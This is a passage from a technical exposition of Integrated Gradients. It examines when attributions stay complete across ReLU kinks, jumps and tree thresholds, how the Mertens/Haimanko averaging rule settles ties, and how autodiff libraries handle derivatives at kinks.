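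Rademacher's theorem does apply to g, which is a Lipschitz function of the single variable t. In this example g(t) = t, so g' = 1 at every t, and the integral of g' is 1, the correct change in output. But neither ∂F/∂x₁ nor ∂F/∂x₂ exists on the path, so the formula can't divide this total between the inputs.

The theorem also requires more than the existence of partial derivatives. A ReLU network can compute the median of three inputs, because the median equals x₁ + x₂ + x₃ minus the largest and smallest inputs. At a point (t, t, t), changing one input leaves the other two equal to t, so the median stays at t. All three partial derivatives therefore exist and equal 0 at every point on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The attributions are all 0, although the output rises from 0 to 1.

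Step 2 holds because the median is Lipschitz, but the chain rule fails. Moving all three inputs together raises the median at rate 1, but the partial derivatives add up to 0, so the median is not differentiable anywhere on this path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define IG whenever the partial derivatives exist for almost every t, and they derive completeness from the fundamental theorem of line integrals. The median satisfies their definition but violates completeness, so the stronger condition of Lerma and Lucas is needed.

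Sarpong and Commey assume instead that F is differentiable on the path and that its gradient is integrable. If this means differentiable at every point, it guarantees completeness even when the gradient is discontinuous, but it excludes any path with a kink. At ReLU kinks, they interpret the partial derivatives as subgradients, which are slopes chosen from the range between those on either side. This is unnecessary when the path only crosses kinks, because a few missing values don't change the integral. When the path runs along a kink, different choices of subgradient can give different attributions.

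### Crossing kinks does no harm

In the running example, F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the output along the path is g(t) = ReLU(3t − 1). F is Lipschitz with constant √5, the length of its gradient (2, 1) where the ReLU is on. It is differentiable at every point of the path except (1/3, 1/3), where the ReLU switches on. Both conditions hold, so the attributions found earlier, 4/3 and 2/3, add up to the output change of 2.

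Cutting the path at t = 1/3 gives the same conclusion without Lebesgue integrals. On the first piece F is constantly 0, and on the second it equals 2x₁ + x₂ − 1. Each formula is C1, so the original proof applies to each piece. The first piece contributes F(1/3, 1/3) − F(0, 0) and the second contributes F(1, 1) − F(1/3, 1/3). Because F is continuous, both pieces have the same value at the kink, so it cancels in the sum.

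The same argument works for any finite number of kinks, so the exact integral is still complete even if a path through a large ReLU network crosses thousands of them. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) points out that the theorem extends to continuous, piecewise-differentiable models. "Piecewise" must mean finitely many pieces along the path, because the Cantor function is also differentiable on each of its infinitely many flat stretches.

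A path can also start on a kink. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The function has a kink wherever x₁ = x₂, which includes the baseline. But the path passes through (t, 3t), so x₁ is the smaller input for all t > 0. The partial derivatives there are 1 and 0, and the attributions are 1 and 0, which sum to the output change of 1. If the input were (1, 1), the whole path would lie on the kink.

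### What a jump leaves out

A jump breaks step 2 even when the path crosses it only once. JumpReLU with threshold 1, applied to 2x₁ + x₂, outputs 2x₁ + x₂ if this sum exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise. Its gradient is the same as the running example's except on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1. It is (0, 0) below the line and (2, 1) above it. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG therefore returns the same attributions, 4/3 and 2/3, which sum to 2. But the output rises from 0 to 3. The missing 1 is the height of the jump at t = 1/3, which the gradient on either side does not reflect.

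More generally, suppose that a path meets finitely many jumps, and that F satisfies the conditions of the gradient theorem on each stretch between them. Applying the theorem to each stretch and adding up gives

ΣᵢIGᵢ = F(x) − F(x') − (sum of the jumps),

where an upward jump counts as positive and a downward jump as negative. A step function consists of nothing but its jump, so its attributions are all 0.

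Users often check completeness to see whether they have computed IG accurately. If the check fails because the output jumps, computing the integral more accurately will not fix it. The check can also pass when there are jumps. If the output jumps up by 1 and later down by 1, the total is correct even though the attributions omit both changes.

### Dividing a jump among the inputs

One can credit a jump to the inputs by replacing it with a steep but smooth rise, computing IG, and letting the steepness grow. Let F_k(x) = σ(k(w·x − b)), where σ is the sigmoid, w·x is the weighted sum Σᵢwᵢxᵢ, and k sets the steepness. As k grows, F_k approaches a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary w·x = b. Suppose the baseline x' lies below this boundary and the input x above it, so w·x' < b < w·x.

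Along the path, the quantity w·x − b takes the value u(t) = w·x' − b + tD, where D = w·(x − x') is its total change. The partial derivative of F_k in input i is wᵢkσ'(ku(t)), so

IGᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ kσ'(ku(t)) dt.

The remaining integral is the same for every input. By the chain rule, σ(ku(t)) changes at the rate Dkσ'(ku(t)), so the integral equals the total change in σ(ku(t)) divided by D. This gives

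IGᵢ = [wᵢ(xᵢ − x'ᵢ) / w·(x − x')] × [F_k(x) − F_k(x')].

As k grows, the second bracket tends to 1, the height of the jump. If the jump instead has height J, input i receives J times the first bracket. Its share depends on its weight and how far it moved, relative to the total for all inputs.

The first bracket does not contain k, so the split is the same for a gentle sigmoid as for a steep one. The same calculation works for any C1 function of w·x, so the split does not depend on the sigmoid either. The running example also depends only on a weighted sum, which is why its attributions are in the ratio 2 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn list a version of this property as an axiom called proportionality, which requires the attributions to be proportional to the inputs if F depends only on their unweighted sum and the baseline is zero.

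In the JumpReLU example, the jump of 1 splits into 2/3 for x₁ and 1/3 for x₂. Adding these to 4/3 and 2/3 gives attributions of 2 and 1, which sum to the full change of 3. The shares always add up to 1, but a single share can be negative or greater than 1. For example, if the weights are 2 and −1 and both inputs rise by 1, the shares are 2 and −1.

The formula extends to curved boundaries. In a mixture-of-experts model with hard routing, for instance, the boundary is where the difference r(x) between two routing scores is zero. If r is C1 and changes at a nonzero rate as the path crosses the boundary, ∂r/∂xᵢ at the crossing replaces wᵢ. Dividing by Σⱼ(∂r/∂xⱼ)(xⱼ − x'ⱼ) again makes the shares add up to 1.

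### The split depends on the smoothing

Having the sigmoid rise evenly along the whole boundary is a choice. Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) warn in *Generalized Integrated Gradients* that other sequences of continuous functions can approach the same jump but produce different attributions in the limit.

For example, suppose each approximation replaces the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1 with a staircase of short vertical and horizontal segments and smooths the jump across it. Where a path crosses a vertical segment, the function depends only on x₁, so x₁ gets the whole jump. Where it crosses a horizontal segment, x₂ gets the whole jump. Making the stairs finer never brings the attributions for a single path to 2/3 and 1/3, because one input always gets the whole jump.

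The average over many parallel paths in the direction (1, 1) is correct. The line drops two units for every unit it moves to the right, so the vertical segments are twice as long as the horizontal ones. Two thirds of the paths therefore cross a vertical segment, and one third cross a horizontal one.

### Tree models and mixed models

Decision trees have boundaries of this kind. A tree compares one input at a time with a threshold and outputs a constant for each combination of results. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, adds up the outputs of many trees. The resulting function is constant between thresholds, so ordinary IG assigns an attribution of 0 to every input.

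At a threshold on input j, the boundary is xⱼ = c and every weight except wⱼ is 0, so the share formula assigns the whole jump to input j. *TreeIG* (Hentschel, 2026) uses this to build an exact method for tree models. The path reaches a threshold c on input j at t = (c − x'ⱼ)/(xⱼ − x'ⱼ). The method finds all such crossings between t = 0 and t = 1, discards those in branches that the path does not enter, and measures the change in output at each of the rest. The attribution of input j is the sum of the changes at its own thresholds. Together, the changes at all thresholds equal the total change in output along the path, so completeness holds exactly.

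Hentschel justifies the sum with distributional derivatives. In this sense, the derivative of a unit step is a Dirac impulse, an idealised spike with no width and an area of 1, and integrating over the spike recovers the jump. Hentschel therefore describes the method as the exact evaluation of IG, which is true for distributional derivatives. With the ordinary derivative that Sundararajan and colleagues use, the exact value is 0, so it seems more accurate to call the method an extension of IG.

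Hentschel tested whether the extension agrees with ordinary IG when trees approximate a smooth function. The target was sin(x₁) + x₂²/2 + 3x₁x₂/4 with baseline (0, 0). Its integral has a closed form, which attributes sin(x₁) + 3x₁x₂/8 to x₁ and x₂²/2 + 3x₁x₂/8 to x₂. With five trees of depth 1, paths crossed 1.3 thresholds on average, and the tree attributions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 and 0.70 for the two inputs. With 200 trees of depth 4, paths crossed 140 thresholds on average and both correlations reached 0.99. This is consistent with the staircase argument that many small jumps average out. A smooth target is the favourable case, though. If the target had one large jump across a slanted line, a single fine-grained tree could still attribute the whole jump to one input.

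When the path reaches several thresholds at the same time, dividing the credit requires an extra rule. Suppose a tree outputs 1 only if x₁ and x₂ are both at least 1/2, and the baseline is (0, 0). For the input (1, 0.9), x₁ reaches its threshold at t = 0.5, but the output stays at 0 until x₂ reaches its threshold at t ≈ 0.556, so x₂ gets all the credit. For (0.9, 1), x₁ gets all the credit. For (1, 1), both inputs reach their thresholds at t = 0.5, and the path alone doesn't determine how to split the credit. Hentschel accepts several conventions but calls it more principled to average over the possible orders of crossing, which here gives each input 1/2.

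That rule is close to one in earlier work by Merrill and colleagues on models that combine trees with neural networks. They worked at ZestFinance, which built models for lenders, and US lenders have to explain their decisions on loan applications. A typical model might feed the scores of a boosted tree model and a neural network into a nonlinear function that converts them to a ranking. Ordinary IG would miss the jumps from the trees, and the nonlinear function makes it hard to explain the two parts separately and add the results.

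The method cuts the path wherever it meets a tree threshold and applies ordinary IG between cuts, where the function is continuous. At each cut, it adds the jump in the function's value to the attribution of the feature whose threshold the path crossed. Where several thresholds meet at one point, it weights the possible orders of crossing as the Shapley value does. The paper proves that this is the only method that satisfies a list of axioms. Two of them are that a feature with the same value in the baseline and the input gets no credit, and that swapping the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every attribution.

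Merrill and colleagues checked the method by training three boosted tree models on a two-dimensional data set with a third input added. The method gave the third input no credit when it was pure noise, some credit when it was an equal mix of noise and the correct answer, and all of the credit when it was the correct answer. This test shows that the attributions are sensible in a simple case, but it would not distinguish between rival ways of splitting a jump at a corner.

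The paper describes neural networks as infinitely differentiable everywhere, but the network in one of its experiments has two ReLU layers. The gradient theorem still applies there as long as the path crosses the kinks rather than running along them. The proof's restriction to thresholds on single inputs is more serious, because a jump inside a neural network, such as a routing change or a rounded activation, is usually triggered by a quantity that combines many inputs, which makes its boundary slanted or curved. For such boundaries, Merrill and colleagues suggest assigning credit along the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but their proof does not cover them.

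Hentschel proposes a variant for models whose internal structure is unknown. It evaluates the model at points along the path, finds the intervals where the output changes, and moves one input at a time across each interval to see which one reproduces the change. Hentschel says it applies to any piecewise-constant model, but it has the same restriction, since it relies on a single input being responsible for each jump.

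For a step function at 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the result depends on where the sampled points fall. If the crossing lies in the first third of the interval between two neighboring sampled points, moving either input alone across that interval reproduces the jump. In the middle third only x₁ does, and in the last third neither does. A finer grid shortens the interval but keeps these proportions, so it doesn't resolve the ambiguity. The attribution has to be split using the slope of the boundary, as in the steep-sigmoid formula.

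## Paths that run along a kink

Crossing a kink does no harm, but a path that runs along one can leave IG with nothing to integrate.

### An input with no attributions

In Lerma and Lucas's example, F(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). From any point (t, t) on the path, raising x₁ raises the maximum at rate 1, but lowering x₁ leaves the maximum at t. The slope in x₁ is therefore 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and the same is true for x₂. Neither partial derivative exists on the path, so IG is undefined, although the output rises by 1 from baseline to input.

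This example is older than IG. In 1984, Samet and colleagues used the same function and endpoint to show where the Aumann-Shapley price formula fails. They write F as a small optimisation problem, which is to find the smallest y that is at least as large as both x₁ and x₂.

Nearby inputs do not fill the gap, because no choice of attributions at (1, 1) would make them continuous there. If the input is (1 + ε, 1) for a small positive ε, then x₁ is larger than x₂ at every t > 0, so the partial derivatives are 1 and 0, and the attributions are 1 + ε and 0. If the input is (1, 1 + ε), the attributions are 0 and 1 + ε. As ε shrinks to 0, the first pair of attributions tends to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1).

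Moving the baseline as well can produce every split in between. With baseline (δ, 0) and input (1, 1 + ε), x₁ is larger until t = δ/(δ + ε), and x₂ is larger after that. The attributions are (1 − δ) × δ/(δ + ε) for x₁ and (1 + ε) × ε/(δ + ε) for x₂. As δ and ε shrink to 0, each attribution approaches 1/2 if δ = ε, while x₁'s attribution approaches 3/4 if δ = 3ε.

Completeness doesn't help choose among these limits, because the attributions sum to 1 in each of them. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves F unchanged, and the two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so symmetry suggests giving each 1/2 of the credit. But most ties are less symmetric than this one.

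Near a tie, attributions can be large even when the output hardly changes. The function ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is 0 at both (0, 0) and (1, 1), and its kink is also the line x₁ = x₂. For the input (1 + ε, 1), the attributions are 1 + ε and −1, although the output rises by only ε. For (1, 1 + ε), both attributions are 0.

### Where ties come from

The inputs to max-pooling can tie in a uniform region of an image. Suppose a camera has clipped a patch of bright sky to pure white, 255 on the usual scale, and the baseline is a black image. At path parameter t, every pixel in the patch equals 255t. A convolution computes the same weighted sum of neighbouring pixels at each position, so its results are equal throughout the patch, except near the patch's edges. When a max-pooling layer compares these equal results, they tie at every t.

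Such a tie is harmless if a ReLU comes before the pooling and receives negative numbers from every position. The values being pooled are then all 0 and stay at 0 under small changes to the pixels, so there is no kink. If the shared value is positive, there is generally a kink, but the ambiguity is mostly local. The positions in one pooling group depend on overlapping or adjacent patches, so different ways of breaking the tie move credit between nearby pixels, which may not matter to someone looking at a heat map.

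The ambiguity matters more in tabular data, where the tied inputs may have different names and meanings. A lending model that uses the higher of two credit scores contains max(x₁, x₂). If an applicant's two scores are equal, and the baseline's are too, the path runs along the kink. A column that appears twice in the data makes two inputs equal for every applicant, but the path runs along a kink only if the network compares the copies with each other. In the running example, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), setting both inputs to s gives ReLU(3s − 1), so the path crosses the kink once.

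Another cause is a ReLU whose input, or pre-activation, is 0 all along the path. In the first layer, the pre-activation is a weighted sum plus a constant, so it changes linearly along the path and is 0 throughout exactly when it is 0 at both ends. This happens easily with sparse data, such as white digits on a black background. If a unit has no constant term and its only inputs are background pixels, its pre-activation is 0 along the whole path from a black baseline to the image.

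Strictly speaking, this leaves the attributions of those pixels undefined. But the pixels equal their baseline values, so the factor xᵢ − x'ᵢ is 0, and any finite value for the missing derivative would give an attribution of 0. Symmetric monotonicity, one of the axioms that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use to characterise IG, explicitly gives such inputs an attribution of 0. The harder case is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where both inputs change and their effects cancel.

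### Why random inputs avoid ties, and real ones don't

In a piecewise-linear network, the kinks lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which are sets of points that satisfy one linear equation. A straight path that stays on a hyperplane for an interval of t lies on it entirely, including both ends. For a fixed baseline, the inputs whose paths run along a kink therefore lie on finitely many hyperplanes, which have zero volume. An input drawn from any distribution with a probability density avoids them with probability 1. In the running example, the baseline (0, 0) isn't on the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, so no input can make the path run along the kink.

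Kinks can be curved if the network also has smooth nonlinear layers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a network made of analytic layers and ReLU layers is differentiable on an open set that covers all of input space except a set of points with volume zero. Integrating over all rays from the baseline shows that these points take up zero length on almost every ray, so IG exists for almost every input.

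Real data don't have a density in this sense. A pixel usually takes one of 256 values. Four independent, uniformly random pixels would all agree about once in 17 million times, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and clipped highlights, plain backgrounds and black borders make exact agreement common. If a dataset has a duplicated column, every row lies on the hyperplane x₁ = x₂. So although the theorem holds for almost every input, it may fail for most of the inputs people want to explain.

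Adding a little noise to the input moves the path off the kink, but the noise then determines the attributions. For max(x₁, x₂), whichever variable gets the larger perturbation receives all the attribution. A noisy baseline has the same effect, because the variable that starts larger stays larger until t = 1.

### Restricting the domain

One response is to say that IG has no answer in these cases. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn define an attribution method as a function of a triple, made up of an input, a baseline and a model, and allow it to be defined on only some triples. For IG, the allowed triples are those where each partial derivative exists for almost every t. They state their axioms only for triples in a method's domain. Symmetry therefore demands nothing of IG at (1, 1) for the max function, and their uniqueness theorems compare IG only with methods on the same domain. (As the median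 example showed, completeness still fails for some of these triples.)

Samet and colleagues had also restricted the domain, but by limiting the cost functions to those that give the lowest cost of shipping goods from several depots to several destinations. They proved that the kinks in this cost lie on finitely many hyperplanes. On each hyperplane, a weighted sum of the quantities is constant, and no weight is negative. When all quantities grow in proportion from zero, such a sum keeps rising, so the path meets each hyperplane at most once. The kink of max(x₁, x₂) is at x₁ − x₂ = 0, where one weight is negative, which allows a path to stay on it.

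Restricting the domain keeps the theorems simple, but it makes IG awkward to use on sums of models. For example, the functions max(x₁, x₂) and min(x₁, x₂) add up to x₁ + x₂. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), IG gives the sum attributions of 1 and 1 but is undefined for max and min. The restriction also leaves a user with a uniform image without an explanation. The user may not notice, because software applies a fixed convention at ties and still returns numbers.

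### Averaging over random directions

The other response comes from game theory, where kinks along the path are hard to avoid. A standard example is a glove market, where x₁ left gloves and x₂ right gloves are worth min(x₁, x₂), the number of pairs. When x₁ = x₂, the straight path from zero runs along the kink.

Mertens proposed, in work first circulated in 1983 and published in a journal in 1988, to take the derivative at a point slightly off the path and average over the direction of the displacement. Haimanko turned this into a pricing rule for cost functions, called the Mertens mechanism. The price of good j is

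φⱼ(f, a) = E[ ∫₀¹ df(ta, a∗X, eⱼ) dt ].

The symbols have the following meanings.

- f is the cost function, with f(0) = 0, and a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists the final quantities. For a network, f(z) = F(x' + z) − F(x') and a = x − x', so ta corresponds to the point at path parameter t.
- X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) is a list of independent random numbers from the standard Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + u²)). Its graph is a symmetric bump, like that of the normal distribution, but extreme values are much more common.
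- a∗X is the list (a₁X₁, …, aₙXₙ), so each good's random displacement is proportional to its quantity.
- df(p, y) is the rate at which f changes when one sets off from the point p in direction y. It is a one-sided derivative, and it exists at a kink.
- df(p, y, eⱼ) is the rate at which df(p, y) changes when the j-th entry of y increases. In effect, one steps an infinitesimal distance from p in direction y, which leaves the kink, and measures the slope in input j there.
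- E averages over X.

Multiplying the price by aⱼ gives the attribution of input j.

If f is differentiable at ta, df(ta, a∗X, eⱼ) is the ordinary partial derivative, whatever the direction a∗X. The rule therefore agrees with IG on paths that only cross kinks, and still gives 4/3 and 2/3 in the running example. The Cauchy distribution has no mean, but the average exists when f is Lipschitz because the slopes being averaged cannot exceed the Lipschitz constant.

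For max(x₁, x₂) with a = (1, 1), setting off from (t, t) in direction y changes the maximum at rate max(y₁, y₂). The slope of this in y₁ is 1 if y₁ > y₂ and 0 if y₁ < y₂. Substituting X for y and averaging gives the probability that X₁ > X₂, which is 1/2 because the two numbers have the same distribution. The integral over t is also 1/2, and so is the price of the second good. The attributions are 1/2 and 1/2. (Replacing the ReLU in ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ with softplus gives the same result here.)

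The rule also corrects the attributions for the median of three inputs on the path from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), where IG gives every input zero although the output rises by 1. Near the path, the slope in x₁ is 1 when X₁ is the middle one of the three random numbers, which happens with probability 1/3. The same is true of the other two inputs, so each input gets an attribution of 1/3.

Mertens shows that for piecewise-linear functions in general, the result is a weighted average of the gradients of the pieces that meet on the path. Each weight is the probability that the random direction leads into that piece. One could estimate the attributions by shifting the whole path a tiny distance in direction a∗X, computing IG, and repeating with new random numbers. Only the direction matters, so one can first scale a∗X to length 1 to keep an extreme draw from moving the path too far. With 100 draws,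 an attribution of 1/2 in the max example would have a standard error of 0.05.

### Why the distribution has to be Cauchy

Two tied inputs get 1/2 each under any symmetric noise, so the max example is no reason to prefer one distribution over another. The choice of distribution matters when somebody merges or splits features.

For max(y₁, y₂, y₃) with a = (1, 1, 1), each input gets 1/3 by symmetry. Suppose the third quantity was recorded in two halves, so that y₃ = x₃ + x₄ and each half moves from 0 to 1/2. Splitting the quantity should not change its total credit, so each half should get 1/6.

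The random displacement of y₃ changes from X₃ to X₃/2 + X₄/2. If the Xs are standard Cauchy, this average is also standard Cauchy, so the third quantity still has probability 1/3 of being the largest. If they are standard normal, the average has standard deviation 0.71 instead of 1, and the probability falls to about 0.304 because a less variable number is less likely to be the largest of three. Splitting y₃ into more and more equal parts would lower it further, towards 1/4.

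This works because the scales of independent Cauchy variables add. If X₃ and X₄ are independent and standard Cauchy, and c and d are positive, then cX₃ + dX₄ has the same distribution as (c + d)X₃. For independent normal variables, the variances add instead, so the distribution of the average narrows.

Mertens proves the converse, that no other choice is consistent in this way. The argument begins with many separate groups of players that differ only in their labels. The groups' displacements must be interchangeable, so de Finetti's theorem lets one treat them as independent draws from a common distribution. Pooling n of the groups produces another group of the same kind, so the average of n draws must have the same distribution as a single draw. Apart from constants, only Cauchy distributions have this property for every n. Their centre and width can vary, but the value doesn't depend on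 either as long as the width is positive.

Mertens calls it surprising that symmetry rules out the normal distribution. Earlier work had approximated these games with finite ones, which led to normally distributed displacements. The answer depended on how finely the approximation divided each group of players.

### Haimanko's uniqueness theorem

Haimanko asks which pricing rules satisfy five axioms.

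- **Cost sharing:** the prices times the quantities add up to the total cost. This is completeness.
- **Additivity:** the prices for a sum of two cost functions are the sums of their prices.
- **Consistency:** if several goods affect the cost only through their total quantity, each has the price that a single merged good would have.
- **Rescaling invariance:** changing the units of a good changes its price per unit accordingly.
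- **Monotonicity:** if f − g never decreases when quantities increase, no price under f is lower than under g.

The dummy axiom follows from rescaling and consistency. Suppose the cost doesn't depend on good j, and split the good into two parts that enter the cost function with weights α and 1 − α. Swapping the parts doesn't change the cost, so symmetry (a special case of consistency) gives them equal prices. But rescaling and consistency make the prices proportional to α and 1 − α. If α isn't 1/2, both conditions can hold only if good j has price 0.

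The theorem is that the Mertens mechanism is the only rule satisfying all five axioms on each of two classes of cost functions. The first class contains convex Lipschitz functions with non-decreasing marginal costs to scale, meaning that the cost of adding a little more of any good never falls as all quantities grow in proportion. The second contains continuous, piecewise-linear functions that have finitely many pieces and are non-decreasing in each quantity. Functions in both classes equal 0 when all quantities are 0. The running example and max(x₁, x₂) belong to both classes, while min(x₁, x₂) belongs only to the second because it isn't convex.

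Consistency is what singles out the Cauchy distribution here too. For piecewise-linear functions, a rule with normal displacements would satisfy the other four axioms.

Other work also supports the Mertens value. *Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies* (Haimanko, 2002) shows that, in markets with a continuum of traders of finitely many types, a different set of four axioms again leaves only the Mertens value. The game theorist Abraham Neyman later defined a value for non-differentiable games as a limit of averaged marginal contributions. *Values of Nondifferentiable Vector Measure Games* (Edhan, 2012) shows that this value is the same as the Mertens value, up to a technical choice about how to take limits.

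### From cost functions to networks

A typical network is in neither of Haimanko's classes, because it isn't convex and raising an input often lowers its output. Additivity still seems to be enough to extend the theorem to piecewise-linear networks, but this is an inference from Haimanko's result, which concerns cost functions.

Let f be any continuous piecewise-linear function with f(0) = 0, and choose K large enough that no slope of f is below −K. Then g(z) = f(z) + K(z₁ + … + zₙ) never decreases, so it belongs to the second class and the theorem determines its prices. The added term also belongs to that class, and its prices are all K. By additivity, each price for f must equal the corresponding price for g minus K. Haimanko uses a similar subtraction in the proof to extend the rule to all piecewise-linear functions.

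For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) falls as x₂ rises, at a rate of at most 1. Adding x₁ + x₂ gives the nondecreasing function max(x₁, x₂) + x₁, whose prices at (1, 1) are 3/2 and 1/2. Subtracting the added term's contribution of 1 from each price leaves attributions of 1/2 and −1/2. These sum to 0, which is the change in output. They lie halfway between the two one-sided limits, (1, −1) and (0, 0).

Haimanko's quantities all increase from zero, but an input can be lower than its baseline. Reversing that input's sign and adjusting the network to match fixes this. The change doesn't affect IG's attributions, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn include this property in their axiom of affine scale invariance. Inputs that equal their baselines can be held constant and given an attribution of 0.

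The argument covers networks built from weighted sums, ReLU, leaky ReLU and max-pooling. It doesn't cover networks that combine max-pooling with GELU or attention, which are generally neither piecewise linear nor convex. One can still evaluate the formula for these networks, but the theorem doesn't show that it is the only reasonable rule. In the 2002 paper, Haimanko describes uniqueness as an open question for more general spaces of games.

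Consistency may also be less compelling for networks than for costs. It implies the proportionality axiom for inputs that affect the output only through their sum. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom looks more natural for shared costs than for machine learning. The axiom is easiest to defend when the features are parts of one quantity, such as spending recorded in two accounts. The case for the Cauchy distribution over another symmetric one is weaker for pixels or unrelated measurements.

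Averaging also does not make the attributions continuous. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0), the Mertens mechanism attributes 1/2 to each variable at the input (1, 1), but at (1.001, 1) it agrees with IG and attributes 1.001 to x₁ and 0 to x₂.

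## What automatic differentiation returns at a kink

Software that computes IG never reports a missing derivative. The widely used neural network libraries PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX compute gradients by automatic differentiation. They break a network into elementary operations such as additions, multiplications and ReLUs, look up a programmed derivative for each, and combine these derivatives with the chain rule. The programmed derivative needs a value even at a kink, so the library's developers choose one by convention.

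In the running example, F = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1), the path from (0, 1) to (1/2, 0) runs along the kink, so the ReLU's input is 0 at every t. Under the usual convention, ReLU'(0) = 0, the software returns the gradient (0, 0) everywhere on the path, and both attributions are 0. With ReLU'(0) = 1 instead, the gradient would be (2, 1) and the attributions would be 1 and −1. Both pairs of attributions sum to 0, the change in output.

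### Conventions in the main libraries

The JAX documentation gives 0 as the derivative of ReLU at 0. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) report the same value for TensorFlow and PyTorch in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*.

PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* lists general rules, to be tried in order. If the derivative exists, use it. If the function is convex near the point, use the subgradient of smallest norm, which for ReLU means the number closest to 0 between the slopes 0 and 1. Concave functions get the same treatment. Otherwise, extend the derivative by continuity, even if the result is infinite, as it is for √z at 0. (A program that evaluates the gradient of √z at a baseline of 0 will therefore return infinity, although the exact attribution is finite.)

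The rules for ties are less uniform. According to PyTorch's *torch.amax* page, torch.amax splits the gradient evenly between tied values, and so does torch.max when it takes the maximum of a whole array. When torch.max works along one axis, only the element whose index it returns gets any gradient. Python's built-in max picks the first of the tied values, as a user shows in the forum thread *Difference between SelectBackward and MaxBackward1*. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) reports that libraries also use the first tied position for max-pooling.

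| Code for max(x₁, x₂) | Gradient when x₁ = x₂ |
|---|---|
| torch.maximum, torch.amax, or torch.max of the whole array | (1/2, 1/2) |
| torch.max along one axis | 1 for the element whose index it returns, 0 for the other |
| Python's built-in max | (1, 0) |
| Max-pooling | (1, 0) |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ | (0, 1) |
| ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁ | (1, 0) |

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two inputs are equal at every t and each increases by 1, so the attributions equal the gradient in the table.

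A reply in another thread, *Gradient of `maximum` and `minimum` functions*, justifies the even split by the smallest-norm rule, since (1/2, 1/2) is the shortest vector on the segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Max-pooling doesn't follow that rule. At a four-way tie it returns (1, 0, 0, 0), which has length 1, while an even split has length 1/2. A user in a third thread, *What is the gradient of relu(x) = max(0, x)*, says that the rules are guidance and that developers implement each function case by case, which seems right.

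### The answer depends on how the code is written

The last two rows of the table follow from ReLU'(0) = 0. In both expressions the ReLU receives 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient, so the gradient comes only from the added term, which is x₂ in ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and x₁ in ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Both expressions equal max(x₁, x₂) everywhere, but all the attribution goes to x₂ in the first and to x₁ in the second. This breaks implementation invariance, because rewriting a line of code can reverse the attributions without changing any output.

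No value s for ReLU'(0) removes the problem. The two versions of max have gradients (s, 1 − s) and (1 − s, s), which agree only if s = 1/2. But ReLU(ReLU(z)) is the same function as ReLU(z), and automatic differentiation gives them slopes of s² and s at 0, which agree only if s is 0 or 1.

IG is undefined in these examples, but automatic differentiation can return a wrong derivative even where a correct one exists. Lee and colleagues discuss ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z), which always equals z, so its derivative at 0 is 1, but automatic differentiation returns 0. *The structure of conservative gradient fields* (Lewis and Tian, 2021) gives a formula that always outputs 0, yet one TensorFlow implementation returns a derivative of 1 for it at 0.

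Such an error can spread along a whole path. Consider

F(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₂,

which simplifies to x₁. The true attributions for baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1) are 1 and 0. Both ReLUs receive 0 at every t, so the software returns the gradient (0, 1) and attributions of 0 and 1. The input that has no effect on F gets all the credit, which violates the dummy axiom.

Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias (a trainable added constant), automatic differentiation returns the true derivative with respect to the weights and biases wherever that derivative exists. The result doesn't cover the derivative with respect to the inputs, which IG needs. In the example, F is smooth in x₁ and x₂, but giving either ReLU a small bias would make its kink appear in F. F is therefore not differentiable in the biases, and the theorem doesn't guarantee a true gradient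 there.

### Conservative fields

All the wrong or arbitrary attributions so far have had the right sum. The explanation comes from *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, in which Bolte and Pauwels (2020) wanted to describe mathematically what automatic differentiation computes at kinks.

The Clarke subdifferential, the standard generalised derivative, does not always contain the value that automatic differentiation returns. For a locally Lipschitz function F (one that is Lipschitz near every point), it assigns a set of vectors to each point p. This set contains every limit that the gradients of F can have as p is approached through points where F is differentiable, along with all weighted averages of those limits. For max(x₁, x₂) at a tie, the limits are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the set contains every (s, 1 − s) with s between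 0 and 1. For ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z)/2, the slope is 1/2 to the left of 0 and 1 to the right, so the set at 0 is the interval from 1/2 to 1. Automatic differentiation returns 0, which lies outside this interval.

Bolte and Pauwels start from integration instead. Their conservative field D also assigns a set of vectors D(p) to each point p, and it must satisfy three conditions.

- Each D(p) is nonempty, closed and bounded.
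- D has a closed graph: if points pₖ tend to p, and vectors vₖ in D(pₖ) tend to v, then v is in D(p).
- For every absolutely continuous path γ that returns to its starting point, ∫₀¹ max v·γ'(t) dt = 0, where the maximum is over all v in D(γ(t)).

The third condition resembles the one for a conservative force in physics, which does no net work around a loop. Following the loop backwards shows that the integral with the minimum in place of the maximum is also 0. The maximum is never below the minimum, so the two are equal for almost every t, which means that all the vectors in D(γ(t)) have the same dot product with γ'(t).

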